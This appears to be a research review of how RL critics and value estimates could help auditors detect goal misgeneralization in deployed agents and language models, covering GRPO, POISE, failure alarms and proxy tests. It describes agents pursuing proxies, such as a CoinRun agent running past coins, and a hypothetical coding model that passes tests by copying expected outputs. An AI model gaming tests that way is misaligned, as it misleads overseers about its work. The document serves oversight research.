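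The heroin example is a stronger argument against equating values with reward than against equating them with a critic's estimates. The critic of someone who has never taken heroin hasn't been trained on the drug's effects, so its estimate may be low even though the reward would be high. Herd conceded that people act out of habit without consulting the critic. But because the critic trained those habits, Herd considered it still in charge, "minus generalization errors". That exception matters a great deal for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose problem is how its habits generalize.

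Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, argues that an agent's motives consist of the computations that training has reinforced. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognize trash and carry it there. The robot might later learn that pressing a button delivers reward, but it wouldn't necessarily want to press it, because training never reinforced a desire for reward. Turner has since limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He suspects that the most important factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at run time.

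This leaves much less conflict with Herd. Herd's view is most plausible for agents that choose actions by rating the outcomes they predict, while Turner's fits agents that act directly from a trained policy. People seem to do both, so the human examples can't show which view applies to a particular AI.

The name of the training algorithm also doesn't settle whether the policy and the value estimates can diverge, because a policy can learn to evaluate its options internally. One reply to Turner describes a choice between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a simple network to pull the left lever, and the network will keep pulling it if the rewards are later swapped. But a recurrent network, which has memory, can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further change to its weights, if it trains on many such swaps and receives its past rewards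 as input.

A few failures might be enough. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. Each failure then multiplies by nine the odds that the levers have been swapped, so odds that start at 1 to 1,000 favor a swap after four failures in a row. A network that learned this rule would be pursuing reward as it acted, even without a critic. Any value estimates it had would be somewhere in the policy's own activity.

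Others argue that a value function can be a useful model of a policy even if it doesn't match the trained critic. The PPO policy that goes right 95% of the time behaves like a temperature-1 agent that values right about 2.9 more than left, since $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Those values describe the policy's behavior even though its critic predicts a return 1 higher for left.

Turner answers that people can nearly always invent a reward function to explain behavior they have already seen. For example, many reward functions fit a mouse that always found cheese in the top-right corner during training, including one that rewards the bottom-left corner in every new maze. Most of them would not have predicted what the mouse did. A value function fitted to behavior is therefore informative only if it predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Brown and Young's scores for their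 maze agents passed such a test without using a critic's output.

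## Language models trained without a critic

An auditor can read a critic's estimates only if training produced a critic. Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning without one. Their training programs compare several answers to the same prompt instead, so no value function remains when training ends. In 2026, several research groups brought value estimates back in other forms. These estimates predict whether a model will succeed at a graded task, not what it is pursuing.

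### A value for every prefix

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In the usual setup, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, called the prefix, and the action is the next token. On math problems, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. There is no earlier reward and usually no discounting, so the value of a prefix is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there.

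With PPO, the critic is typically a second language model of about the same size as the policy. After every token, its final layer outputs a single value estimate instead of probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. It sets up the equation correctly, which raises the chance to 70%, then makes an arithmetic slip, which lowers it to 10%, and gives a wrong answer. If the critic is accurate, the one-step TD errors for these three steps are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1. Training would make the correct setup more likely and the slip less likely, even though the answer was wrong. Shan and colleagues consider this ability to credit individual steps the main reason to have a critic.

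Developers often set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 when they train language models with PPO. The advantage of each step is then the final reward minus the value of the prefix before it, which gives −0.4, −0.7 and −0.1. The slip still gets the largest penalty, but the correct setup gets one too, and only an average over many responses would show that the setup helped. The critic is only a baseline at these settings, so its errors don't change the expected update.

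### Why many developers dropped the critic

One reason to train language models without a critic is the computing resources a critic requires. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe critic training as notoriously unstable and resource-intensive, since the critic is typically as large as the policy. Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for training.

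The estimates were also often poor. Shan and colleagues tested whether larger critics would do better. They kept one policy fixed, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success from partial solutions to math problems. They ran each setup with 10 random seeds. The average error was about the same at every critic size, and results varied sharply between seeds.

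They suggest that part of the problem is that the critic has to estimate the value in one step. An ordinary critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers and outputs a value. To judge a half-finished solution, it might have to work through the rest, which could take more sequential steps than it has layers. They cite a proof that some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve a class of problems that most researchers believe is strictly smaller. Adding parameters wouldn't close that gap, but letting the critic write out intermediate steps could.

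This proof concerns the hardest cases and doesn't establish that ordinary math problems are among them. The flat scaling results fit the theory, but they could also reflect how the critics were trained.

### Baselines from a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with an average. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

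$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier example, the correct setup and the arithmetic slip would therefore get the same penalty.

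Take a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |

The leave-one-out baseline doesn't depend on the response it is compared with, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks this independence but has little effect. Before scaling, the GRPO advantage is always $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, or three quarters of it here, so the update is smaller but has the same direction.

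Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. If only one of the four responses had succeeded, its GRPO advantage would be +1.73 and the others' would be −0.58.

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This is common on easy and hard prompts. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, for example, the responses in a group of eight will all be correct about 43% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps generating responses until the rewards differ.

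Groups also reduce the variety of prompts in a batch. Choi and colleagues show that with $B$ responses in total, $m$ responses per prompt and a fixed baseline, the variance of the policy's update is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. The second term grows with $m$, so a larger group gives a better baseline but also noisier updates from having fewer prompts. Much of the recent interest in value estimates comes from wanting a good baseline without a large group.

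### What is left after training

The group mean of 0.5 applies to one prompt at one point in training. The program uses it only to compute four advantages. When training ends, the developer has a language model that outputs probabilities for the next token, but no function that predicts the reward for a new prompt or a half-finished answer.

The developer can still measure a value directly. If the model continues from a prefix 20 times and 12 of the answers are correct, the prefix has a value of about 0.6. This estimate comes from the policy's own behavior, so it avoids a critic's generalization errors. But it requires 20 runs and a reliable grader, and an auditor may most want a value estimate in unusual situations where no such grader exists.

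Xu and Ding's method stores slightly more information than GRPO does. For each training prompt, it keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and estimates the chance of success as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Before adding a new result, it shrinks both numbers, multiplying them by a factor that depends on how much the policy has changed since the prompt last came up. If both numbers are 4 and the factor is 0.75, they shrink to 3. A success then raises $\alpha$ to 4, and the estimate goes from 0.5 to about 0.57.

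With this baseline, the policy needs to generate only one response per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher than one trained with GRPO, averaged over five difficult math benchmarks. The method leaves a table of success rates that covers only the training prompts.

### How much was lost

Dropping the critic loses little if its estimates were no better than a group average. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hista and Numca* with their State Value Estimation Benchmark. They collected about 5,000 partial answers that a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter policy gave to roughly 1,000 math problems. To get a reference value for each partial answer, they had the policy finish it 20 times and averaged the rewards. They then trained PPO critics of the same size on separate responses from the policy and measured the average absolute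 error of their estimates against the reference values.

| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt | 0.164 |
| Critic on unseen data, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.169 |
| Critic on unseen data, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.161 |
| Critic on its own training data, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.158 |
| Critic on its own training data, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.152 |

The group average gives every partial answer to a problem the same value. If one partial answer has a 0.9 chance of success and another has a 0.1 chance, the average might assign 0.5 to both and be wrong by 0.4 for each. The critic could in principle have told them apart because it had access to the partial answers, but it did about as well as the group average on unseen data.

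Chen and colleagues also compared the estimates directly, because two methods can have equal errors and still make different predictions. When critics were tested on their own training data, the differences between their estimates and the group average clustered tightly around zero. On unseen data the differences were more spread out, which the researchers attribute to undertrained critics. They conclude that PPO's critic collapses to the group average.

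The reference values are also noisy, which makes the differences between methods look smaller relative to the errors. With 20 continuations, the reference for a state with a true value of 0.5 is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would show some error.

A second test used a 3-billion-parameter policy and five kinds of task, including science questions and programming. Critics tested on their own training data beat the group average on all five, by at most 0.021. Averaging the rewards from two continuations of each partial answer was more accurate than the critic on every task.

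Chen and colleagues got better estimates from the policy's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Their method, Hista, looks for similar hidden states among other partial answers to the same problem and averages those answers' final rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. On the five tasks, its error was 0.017 to 0.042 lower than the critic's. Hista has no trained parameters, so a developer could use it after training, but only on prompts for which graded responses are available.

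Other results are more favorable to critics. Shan and colleagues found that the average reward of eight responses was a poor estimate of the value of partial solutions, and that methods with a learned critic needed fewer samples than critic-free methods to reach the same performance. When Choi and colleagues trained two models on six kinds of task, PPO with a full-size critic averaged 57.2 and 49.3 on the test suite, compared with 56.8 and 48.0 for DAPO. These scores measure how well the policy learned, not how accurate the critic was, but they suggest that PPO critics are sometimes useful.

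### Reading value from the policy itself

Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, trains a small linear probe to predict success from the policy's own hidden states. As described earlier, each response's baseline comes from a second response to the same prompt. For each response, the probe receives three kinds of input:

- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt;
- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning;
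- the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain it was as it wrote.

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this comes to 5,123 numbers. The probe is trained to predict the reward of the *other* response, so it estimates the policy's chance of success on the prompt rather than whether the response it is given is correct.

The researchers compared the probe with a separate critic built from the same model as the policy. They used four policies, with up to 120 billion parameters, and five datasets covering math, coding, tool use and instruction following. The probe had a lower average error in 16 of the 20 comparisons. For the Qwen3 model on one math dataset, the probe's error was 0.141 and the critic's was 0.262.

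The comparison favors the probe in two ways. First, the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a response. In a similar test on math problems, a probe given only the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.57 with measured success rates, compared with 0.68 for the critic. Second, both methods trained on 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a critic with billions of parameters. On one coding dataset, the critic's predictions had almost no correlation with success.

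In a fairer test, PPO had a critic that estimated a value for every prefix and trained along with the policy. POISE still scored only slightly higher, 58.1 to 57.2 on one model and 49.9 to 49.3 on the other. A probe that takes almost no compute can therefore work about as well in training as a full-size critic.

The POISE algorithm returns the trained probe and the final policy. A developer could keep using the probe to predict the policy's success on new prompts, as long as the policy's weights didn't change. The probe doesn't estimate a separate value for each step of an answer, and Choi and colleagues leave that to future work.

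### Critics that write out their reasoning

Shan and colleagues kept a separate critic but let it reason before giving a value. Their generative critic receives a problem, a partial solution, and the same kind of details about the policy that improved GPT-5's estimates in their earlier test. It discusses the problem's difficulty and any progress or errors, then gives an integer from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.

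The critic first learned the format from examples written by GPT-5. It then trained on the policy's actual results to become more accurate, and finally trained alongside the policy. In the experiment with a fixed policy, generative critics improved more than ordinary ones as they got larger, and varied less between seeds. In full training runs, policies trained with a generative critic eventually outperformed those with an ordinary critic across six math benchmarks.

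This approach leaves a second language model that can score a partial solution and write an explanation of the score. The explanation could be more useful to an auditor than the score alone, since it might mention an error in the solution. But even when the score is accurate, the written reasons may not be what produced it.

### Critics trained as classifiers

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only the critic's output and loss, leaving the policy update the same as in ordinary PPO. The critic outputs a probability for each of 101 evenly spaced values rather than a single number, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of those values. If the final reward is 1, most of the training target's weight is on values near 1, and the weight tapers off at lower values.

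A 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 18.7 on five competition benchmarks with this critic, 15.9 with an ordinary one and 16.0 with DAPO. A simpler version that only classified outcomes as success or failure scored 15.5, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain, and spreading the target over neighboring values seems to matter.

The ordinary critic was overconfident about partial answers that were likely to fail. Suppose the true chance of success is 10% but the critic predicts 30%. A failure then gets an advantage of −0.3 instead of −0.1, and a success gets +0.7 instead of +0.9. The new critic's predicted chances of success were closer to the actual rates.

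The paper also shows how the critic's output changed over one correct and one incorrect answer to the same competition problem. Early on, the critic split the probability between values near 0 and values near 1. The probability then moved toward 1 for the correct answer and toward 0 for the incorrect one. The critic seems to have followed the progress of each answer, which a group average can't do, although a single pair is weak evidence.

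The full set of probabilities could look more informative than it is. Since the final reward is either 0 or 1, the ideal output for a 50% chance of success puts half the probability on 0 and half on 1. The critic would give this same output whether it had accurately estimated a 50% success rate or couldn't predict the outcome. A developer who kept this critic after training could get a value for any prefix, as with an ordinary PPO critic.

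### One value model for many policies

V0, the value model from Zhang and colleagues, takes a record of the policy's past successes and failures as input, so it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. A developer only has to supply the new policy's record. A small language model with fixed weights converts each prompt into a vector, a trained adapter reduces the vector to a few features, and a statistical model designed for tables of data predicts the chance of success.

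During development, V0 tended to learn a shortcut. If a policy has passed 90% of its past prompts, predicting 0.9 for every new prompt gives a fairly low error without using the prompt. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that trains V0 to score a prompt the policy passed higher than one the same policy failed. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't reduce this loss, so V0 has to learn what distinguishes the prompts.

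V0 was tested on three models during GRPO training. On the ranking measure described earlier, it scored 0.88 to 0.89 during the first pass through the training prompts, while ordinary critics scored 0.64 to 0.73. The critics narrowed the gap over the full run. V0 can also be used after training, and its designers intend it partly for choosing which of several models should receive a prompt. It estimates value only before the model starts to answer, so it can't track how the value changes during a response.

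The methods leave quite different things behind:

| Method | What it estimates | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, RLOO | Success on the current prompt, from a group of responses | No value function |
| Xu and Ding's stored values | Success on each training prompt | A table with no entries for new prompts |
| POISE | Success on a prompt, from the policy's hidden states | A small probe that fits the final policy |
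| Generative critic | Success from a partial solution | A separate language model that gives a score and reasons |
| Categorical critic | Success from any prefix | A full-size critic, if the developer keeps it |
| V0 | Success on a prompt, given a policy's record | A model that can assess other policies |

Most of this work used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. It doesn't show whether the companies with the most capable models train them with critics or keep any value estimates after training.

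### Predicted success is not a goal

All of these methods learn from graded results, so their estimates show how likely a policy is to get a reward, not why it acts as it does. Suppose a coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. One policy tries to write correct programs, while another looks for any way to pass the tests, including copying the expected outputs into its code. If both pass 90% of the time, an accurate value estimate is 0.9 for both.

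None of the papers tested whether its value estimates measure what the model pursues. Their tasks didn't include cases designed to separate the reward from a proxy, so the results can't show whether a value estimate would follow the reward or the proxy.

POISE's signal comes from inside the policy, but its probe learns from reward labels. Like the Pong probes, it therefore doesn't show whether the policy uses the same information to choose its words. Much of the signal may be confidence, since the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had a correlation of 0.78 with success even without the hidden states. A model could be equally confident while pursuing a proxy.

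A researcher could adapt the maze test proposed earlier to a language model that has learned a known proxy. The researcher would write new prompts where pursuing the proxy earns no reward, vary how easily the model can achieve the proxy, and check whether the probe's output changes with that ease.

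## Keeping the critic after training

Developers usually discard the critic after training because the agent can act with the policy alone. *HC2Robot* (2026), a paper on a humanoid robot that crosses rough terrain, describes the usual practice of deploying the actor without the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, note that people who train language models with PPO also rarely save or release the critic.

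### What a developer would have to save

The critic's weights aren't enough on their own. An auditor would also need:

- The policy's weights from the same moment, and a few late checkpoints of both networks. If the critic's estimates were still moving between checkpoints, they may not fit the final policy.
- The reward scaling. Some PPO programs subtract a fixed mean from the final reward and divide by a fixed standard deviation. If these were 6 and 2, an output of 1.5 means a reward of 9, but nobody could tell that from the critic alone.
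- A sample of training states, with the returns that followed them. These show how accurate the critic was in familiar situations.
- A source for all of the critic's inputs. The four-legged robot in *Around the World* (2026) has a critic that takes 22 measurements from the simulator, such as outside forces and exact joint speeds. The deployed actor receives none of them, so this critic couldn't run on the robot's normal inputs.

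In PPO training of language models, the reward often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the critic predicts the reward minus future penalties. Liu and colleagues point out that some programs adjust the size of this penalty during training, and that the final setting is often lost.

### Comparing predicted and realized returns

The simplest use of a saved critic is to check its forecasts. The auditor records the critic's estimate at the start of each deployed episode, then compares it with the discounted return the agent earns.

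Suppose a CoinRun critic predicts 9 on average over 1,000 deployed episodes, and the realized average is 4. Ignoring discounting, each return is 0 or 10, so the standard error of the realized average is about 0.15. Chance can't explain a gap of 5. Something has changed since training, but two very different agents could produce the same gap:

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Clumsy agent | Agent that runs past coins |
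|---|---|---|
| Got the coin | 400 | 400 |
| Died or got stuck | 590 | 10 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 10 | 590 |
| Average predicted return | 9 | 9 |
| Average realized return | 4 | 4 |

To tell a clumsy agent from one that ignores coins, the auditor has to look at how the failed episodes ended, as Langosco and colleagues did when they separated failures of capability from goal misgeneralization. Repeating the failed levels would also help. A clumsy agent with a random 40% chance of success on each try would get the coin at least once in three tries on 78% of levels, while an agent that ignores coins would tend to miss the same ones again. This test isn't conclusive, since a clumsy agent fails at some obstacles every time.

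The auditor can detect a fall in rewards without a critic. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a statistical test that uses only the rewards and accounts for their dependence on one another within an episode. The critic lets the auditor adjust for difficulty. If the deployed levels are longer but otherwise familiar, an accurate critic's forecast falls along with the rewards, so no gap appears between them.

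The lack of a gap doesn't prove that the goal is good either. This agent misses most coins, so an accurate critic would predict 4.

The gap between a critic's estimate and the actual return can grow large even when the policy doesn't change. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a policy and a critic with PPO on many variations of a robot's body. They then froze both networks and searched for better designs by adjusting hundreds of physical parameters to raise the critic's estimate. Without a penalty for straying from a known design for a four-legged robot, the estimate rose from 2.4 to 6.2 while the actual return, which is on a different scale, fell from 27.6 to 8.7. With the penalty, both rose. Since the policy was frozen, the most natural explanation is that it couldn't control the unfamiliar bodies and the critic failed to predict this.

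### Critics as failure predictors

Deployed agents often receive no reward signal, so there may be no return to compare with the critic's value estimate, but the estimate can still serve as a warning.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti et al., 2026) shows why a value function is suited to predicting whether an agent will succeed. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the policy's value, ignoring discounting, is the agent's chance of success, which is also the prediction with the lowest expected squared error.

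In *ACRO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm for two robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They fitted a new critic to about 1,200 recorded episodes of each policy because they had no old one to reuse. In two simulators, the alarm caught 76% and 85% of failures, at a setting where it also went off in about a fifth of the episodes that would have succeeded.

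When the alarm goes off, the robot backs up along its own path to the earlier position with the highest estimated value, and the same policy tries again. On a real robot, this raised the number of completed tasks from 26 to 39 out of 60. In the larger of the two simulated tests, it raised the success rate from 60.7% to 68.0%. Backing up about as often but on a fixed schedule gave a success rate of 59.5%, so using the critic to decide when and where to retry seems to have mattered.

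*UniIntervene* (2026) bases its alarm on the recent trend in value estimates rather than on a single low estimate, because robots pass through low-value moments in normal work, for example when they adjust their grip. Lee and colleagues use the last eight estimates.

How well a critic flags mistakes also depends on its labels. In *ValueFormer* (2026), a critic flagged 35% of mistakes before the human operator reacted, and 95% when its labels included records of when operators took over. But the test also used takeovers to define mistakes, so it measured how well the critic predicted operators' reactions, which aren't always the same as failures.

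Acting on an accurate alarm can still do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when other language models would fail at multi-step tasks. It ranked a failure as riskier than a success about 94% of the time. Yet when its warnings caused one agent to undo its last action and try again, that agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to 38%. Vasudev and colleagues write the change in success as

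$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention helps only if $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$.

In Lee and colleagues' test of 600 simulated episodes, intervention rescued 70 of 236 failures and ruined 26 of 364 successes. That makes $r$ about 30% and $d$ about 7%, so intervention would help whenever the policy failed more than about 19% of the time. In a pilot by Vasudev and colleagues on simulated household tasks, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, so the policy would have to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help.

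None of these alarms can identify a wrong goal, because the estimate should be low both for a robot that has dropped a cup and for one that is carefully carrying it to the wrong shelf.

### Checking which states the policy passes up

An auditor can learn more by comparing the critic's estimates with the policy's choices. This requires a simulator or another way to find out where each action leads. For each decision, the auditor calculates $r + \gamma V(s')$ for every available action and records how far the policy's preferred action falls below the highest value. Repeating this on the saved training states shows how large the shortfall normally is.

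If the shortfall is much larger in deployment, the policy isn't choosing what this critic rates highest. Either the policy or the critic could be wrong. When the CoinRun agent ran through the permeable wall, it moved to states its critic rated lower, but the critic had learned a proxy too.

Random errors in the critic can also create a shortfall where none exists. If ten actions are equally good, the policy will choose an action other than the one with the highest estimate 90% of the time. One remedy is to train two critics separately, then use one to pick the best action and the other to measure the shortfall. This averages out independent errors but not errors that both critics share.

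The test can also miss a wrong goal. Suppose the coin is two steps behind an agent that always moves right. An accurate critic gives 0 to the states on both sides of the agent, because the agent will move right, away from the coin, from either one. A shortfall appears only when the coin is one step away, because the reward for touching it then enters the calculation directly.

### Guiding text with a PPO critic

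Language models make this comparison easy because adding a token to the text gives the next state. Liu and colleagues used it to improve a model's writing rather than to audit the model. In one task, they used PPO to train a GPT-2 model to continue negative passages in a positive tone. They kept the critic and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations a few steps ahead.

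Before writing each token, the program runs 50 simulations. Each one follows a branch of possible text, favoring branches with high estimated value, high probability under the policy and few earlier visits. At the end of the branch, the critic scores the unfinished text, and the program averages that score into the value of every step leading to it. The program then picks the next token based on how often the simulations visited each option.

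| Method | Continuations with a positive tone |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% |
| Best of 50 finished texts, chosen by the critic | 51.5% |
| Policy alone, trained for 500 steps instead of 100 | 75.5% |
| Search guided by the reward model | 81.0% |
| Search guided by the critic | 86.7% |

The critic helped in judging unfinished texts but not in choosing between finished ones, probably because PPO doesn't train it to match the reward of a completed text. A critic can therefore be unreliable just one step beyond the states it was trained on.

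In Liu and colleagues' other tasks, search reduced a measure of toxic language by 34%, made generated background knowledge 12% more useful for answering questions, and raised a chatbot's win rate with human judges by 5 percentage points. The main drawback is that generation could be up to 100 times slower with 50 simulations per token, although the program can reuse part of each search.

In one example, the prompt was "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but the search chose "person", which led to a positive ending. This disagreement is better explained by unfinished learning than by the policy having a different goal from its critic. With nine times more training steps on the same reward, the policy alone reached 86.3%, though its text was less fluent. Continuing the training is a useful check on any shortfall in familiar situations,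 because it should reduce a lack of skill, but it wouldn't correct a proxy that the training data can't distinguish from the reward.

Liu and colleagues recommended that developers save their critics. Later work also uses value estimates to guide text generation, but often trains a value model for the purpose. *ReST-RL* (2025) trains one separately from the policy and uses it to guide search on programming problems. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that value guidance still improved a small reasoning model after PPO training. In robotics, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used their success predictor to choose among actions sampled from a policy, which raised the policy's success rate by 15%.

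### Varying the goal and the proxy separately

The earlier comparisons use whatever situations the agent happens to meet. An auditor who can edit the agent's observations can test more directly which features each output responds to.

For a CoinRun agent, the auditor could take one frame and make four versions, with or without a coin on the left and with or without an end wall on the right. Suppose the results are as follows:

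| Coin on the left | Wall on the right | Value estimate | Log-odds of moving right rather than left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 8 | 3 |
| No | No | 2 | 3 |

Adding the coin raises the value estimate by 1, and adding the wall raises it by 6. Neither affects the policy, which still moves right. This would be good evidence that the critic relies mainly on the wall and that the policy follows a direction. If the critic were tracking the reward while the policy pursued the wall, the coin would have the larger effect on the value estimate and the wall on the policy's log-odds.

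Values and log-odds have different units, so the auditor should compare the coin's effect with the wall's separately for each output. The auditor would also need the agent's average return from each version, as in the maze test proposed earlier.

The edits can mislead, because a network trained only with coins on the right may not recognize one on the left. Removing a coin from its usual place would show whether the network detects coins at all. The auditor should also repeat the test on many frames, since one odd background could affect all four versions.

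### Fitting a new critic to deployed behavior

The old critic learned to predict the returns the policy got during training. To estimate the policy's returns in deployment, an auditor can freeze the policy, collect deployment episodes labeled with the true reward, and train a new critic to predict their returns.

Take the 1,000 episodes from before, and suppose the coin was on the agent's usual route in 400 of them and off it in 600. The old critic predicts 9 in both cases. The new critic's average estimates would depend on why the agent fails:

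| Coin's position | Old critic | New critic, agent runs past coins | New critic, clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the usual route | 9 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Off the usual route | 9 | 0.3 | 4 |

Both agents still have an overall average return of about 4, but the pattern in the new critic's estimates now distinguishes them. For the clumsy agent, the estimates should be lower on levels with hazards such as wide pits, regardless of where the coin is. This test works only if hazards and coin position are unrelated. If levels with stray coins also had more pits, either explanation could produce the middle column.

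The old and new critics may also differ for reasons unrelated to deployment. The old critic learned while the policy was still changing. Shan and colleagues also found that critics' errors varied sharply between random seeds, even when the policy was fixed. A fairer comparison would use several new critics fitted to deployed episodes and several more fitted to episodes on the original training levels, with the same frozen policy and the same fitting method.

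The critic's training data must include failures, though it needn't be huge. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) found that critics fine-tuned only on successful episodes were 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures. Lee and colleagues trained their critic on just 96 episodes, with another 480 for validation and calibration, and it still improved their robot policy in simulation.

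If the agent never turns back for a coin off its route, even a perfect new critic will predict that this agent earns nothing in that case. Its estimates can't show that the coin is worth 10.

### When agreement and disagreement are informative

One objection is that the critic may have learned the same proxy as the policy. Suppose an agent reaches a fork with the true goal on one branch and the proxy on the other, and the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy pursues the proxy. The critic gives a higher value to the branch the policy takes 95% of the time if the policy pursues the true goal, and 70% of the time if it pursues the proxy, because the critic has learned the proxy too. Agreement between them then raises the probability that the policy has the right goal only from 50% to 58%.

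Now suppose the auditor has varied the goal and the proxy separately and found that the critic follows the goal, which cuts the 70% to 10%. Agreement would then raise the probability to 90%.

Disagreement can be informative even without that check. With the original figures, it raises the probability that the policy pursues the proxy to 86%. But if noise made the critic disagree with a good policy 25% of the time instead of 5%, the probability would be only 55%. The auditor can estimate this rate on the saved training states.

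Another objection is that the critic describes an earlier policy. A developer can mostly fix this by freezing the final policy and training the critic a little longer before saving it. Any later change to the policy brings the problem back. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) similarly argues that value functions used to guide text generation don't account for the kinds of text a better policy would produce if they are trained only on the original model's writing.

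The hardest objection to answer is that a critic is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an auditor most needs it. One partial solution is to train several value heads and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bohlinger and Peters tried this on robot designs that they moved progressively further from the originals. For a humanoid, the return fell from 30.6 to 4.4 between two of the designs, while the average estimate fell only from 5.48 to 5.03. Disagreement between the three heads rose from 0.02 to 0.16. But it also reached 0.12 for a four-legged robot that still walked as well as before, so no single threshold would suit both robots.

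Researchers disagree about how much to trust such warnings. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) argues that any change in an environment's dynamics changes the correct values, and that variation in the critic's estimates will reveal the change. But a frozen critic doesn't learn the new values, so its estimates may not change. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) holds that measures of uncertainty about value can handle randomness in an environment but can't recognize disturbances as unfamiliar.

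Disagreement between heads also can't reveal a proxy that all of them have learned. At the end of a CoinRun level with no coin, three heads that relied on the wall would all predict a return of 10. To discover the mistake, someone would have to run the agent from there and record that it received no reward.
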